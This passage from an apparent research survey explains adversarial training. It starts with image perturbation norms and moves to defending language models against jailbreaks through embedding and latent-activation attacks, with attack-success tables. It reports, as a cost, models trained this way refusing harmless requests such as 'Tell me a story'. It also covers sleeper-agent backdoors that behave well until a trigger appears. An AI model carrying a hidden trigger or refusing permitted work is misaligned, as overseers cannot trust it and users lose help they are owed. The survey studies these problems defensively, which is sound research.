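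Talluri also summarises an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. The strongest settings may account for part of that result, since a large enough change defeats any model. But a model's score in a single norm is a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker who can choose any attack.

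The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls overlap, and successful attacks on ordinary models often lie in the overlap. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran ℓ1 attacks while also limiting how much any single number could change. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of images without the extra limit and on 92.7% when no number could change by more than 16/255. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and data set, a limit of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. These attacks could therefore spread the same total change over more of the image. Adversarially trained models responded less consistently to the extra limit, so the result does not show that a model trained for ℓ∞ would resist ℓ1 attacks.

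The choice of norm is largely a convention. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that researchers usually pick p = 1, 2 or ∞ without investigating the alternatives. They wanted attacks that change few pixels and whose changes vary smoothly across the image, because both properties make the changes harder to see. The value of p that best balanced the two was usually between 1.3 and 1.5, and it depended on the model and the data.

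Blur, fog and other natural corruptions test a model differently, because no attacker chooses them. *RobustBench* measures average accuracy over many types and severities of corruption, but worst-case accuracy under attack. Some evidence suggests that small-change training also helps with natural corruptions. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it improved robustness to changes outside the ball, and others in which it made models easier to adapt to new tasks.

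Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Yin and co-authors as evidence that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. In that analysis, adversarial training improved accuracy on images with fine-grained corruption such as noise, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast, which alter an image smoothly over large areas. Averaging accuracy over all corruptions can hide such losses, which would matter a great deal to the maker of a self-driving car.

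Mangal and colleagues reply that the mathematics of the ball is useful even where a ball around the pixels is not. Rotating an image changes many pixels by a large amount, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation. A defender can therefore require the model to give the same answer for every angle up to, say, 10 degrees, which is a ball in one dimension. This method works for any change that a few numbers can describe, as long as the defender thinks of that change beforehand.

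### Distance between texts

Text is harder because small changes in wording can greatly change meaning. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. "Nothing is wrong with that crossing" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only one word with it. A small ball based on the number of changed words would include the contradiction and exclude the paraphrase.

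Text is also made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot shift a word by 0.03 in the direction of a gradient. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ options, and searching for the worst one at every training step takes a great deal of computation. R2D2, the first method to make this kind of adversarial training work for language models, needed about 2,570 forward or backward passes through the model to compute a single attack.

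A language model's first step is to replace each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by any amount, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues put the perturbation ball around each embedding in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). They set the radius to a small fraction of the average embedding's length, such as 5% to 7.5% for models with seven billion parameters.

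Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack changes the embeddings of the request, in ten gradient steps, to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

δ* = the change with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i that maximises log P(ŷ | x + δ).

Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely while the attack is in place, by minimising the average of

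−log P(y | x + δ*) + log P(ŷ | x + δ*).

A model could do well on this objective by refusing everything. The first of the researchers' two methods, CAT, therefore also trains on ordinary conversations. The second, CAPO, instead limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Let h be the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer under attack, minus the same log-odds for the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises the average of

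(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Training therefore pushes the odds of a refusal towards e² ≈ 7.4 times their original value, and penalises the model for going much further.

Each embedding attack takes 20 runs of the model. Over all of training, CAPO needs about 300 times less computation than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times less.

### The cost in refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with real text, using 40 harmful requests and several published attacks. The table shows the highest success rate among three of these attacks. The last two columns measure unnecessary refusals, first on 40 harmless requests and then on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

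| Model and training | Highest attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 87.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 60% | 42.5% | 308 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 10% | 99% | 217 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 77.5% | 100% | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 40% | 97.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 40% | 65% | 20 |
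| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 90% | 2 |

(The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for R2D2.) Training against embedding changes also protects against text attacks in some cases, but not all. The same training without the embedding attack gave almost no protection. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks, but a fourth succeeded on 17.5% of requests, compared with 85% for the original model.

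The refusals came partly from the wording of the training data, in which the harmful requests were mostly commands, such as those beginning "Tell me". The model trained with R2D2 had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it treated harmful requests the same way. This resembles the digits whose meaning changed while the network's answer stayed the same. The harmless requests included "Tell me how to kill a linux process", which is close to a dangerous request in wording but not in meaning.

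Standard tests often miss excessive refusals in conversation. Developers usually run MMLU without chat formatting, and a model that refuses too much with that formatting can still score well without it. After CAT, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only from 60.3% to 56.7%, while its conversation quality score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10.

### Changes to internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the ball further inside the model. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers, called activations. Write f for the layers before a certain point and g for the layers after it. Latent adversarial training minimises the average of

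ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the desired answer and δ is the change, within an ℓ2 radius, that makes a chosen bad answer most likely. The researchers found that it usually worked best to change the activations at four layers, evenly spaced through the network, each with its own limit. Their reason for working there is that later layers represent more abstract features than individual words, so a small change in activations may correspond to a larger and more meaningful change in the text.

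They combined this with embedding attacks and training on refusals. Six kinds of text attack succeeded 9% to 49% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B. Training on refusals alone reduced the highest rate to 14%, and the combined method reduced it to 7%. With the combined method, the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 96.2%, a smaller drop than with R2D2 or embedding attacks alone. The researchers still found ways to get harmful answers from the Llama-3 model by hand.

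Latent adversarial training can also weaken backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. It searches for changes inside the model that produce the bad behaviour, which may resemble the trigger's effect. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models with planted backdoors and scored the safety of the answers with a reward model. For one trigger, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferences, and 2.7 after latent adversarial training. Scores without the trigger were close to those from ordinary training.

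Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. That conclusion is too strong for their experiments, which used keyword triggers and five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. The defender also already knew roughly what the bad behaviour would be.

Their experiments on removing knowledge are another reason for caution. They trained models to forget material on biology and hacking, then retrained them on just two examples of it, repeated up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance in models trained with standard methods and 60% in those trained with latent adversarial training. Much of the knowledge had therefore remained in the models and was easy to recover.

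### From a bounded embedding change to real text

The ball around an embedding usually contains no other text. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of the same length at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. If the ball's radius is 5% of that length, this distance is 28 times as far as the attack in training can reach. An attacker who adds words to a request also creates new positions in the text, which the ball does not cover. For images, a low worst-case loss inside the ball guarantees a low loss for every permitted attack. For text, the attacks that matter lie outside the ball, so experiments have to show whether the protection extends to them.

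Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under one kind of text attack. This is encouraging, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models. When they removed the limit on the size of the embedding change, the attack defeated every model, including the adversarially trained ones. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can change its embeddings this way, though users of an online service can only send text.

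Some theory now addresses why the protection extends to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a much simpler model, with one linear embedding layer, that learns from examples in its prompt. During training, an attacker changes the embeddings of those examples within a radius ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last few examples themselves. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps to explain why training against embedding attacks protects against text attacks, and it led to an additional penalty that improves the method. That paper also cites a 2025 result by Fu and co-authors that training against added text of a certain length can protect against additions whose length grows with the square of that length. These results do not certify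 any full-sized language model.

In mid-2026, researchers still thought text attacks took too much computation for routine use in training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason for attacking embeddings instead, and notes that other work attacks the intermediate layers. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, have defeated many language-model defences. One response, used in the 2025 method MixAT, is to add a limited number of text attacks to the embedding attacks during training. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT or CAPO.
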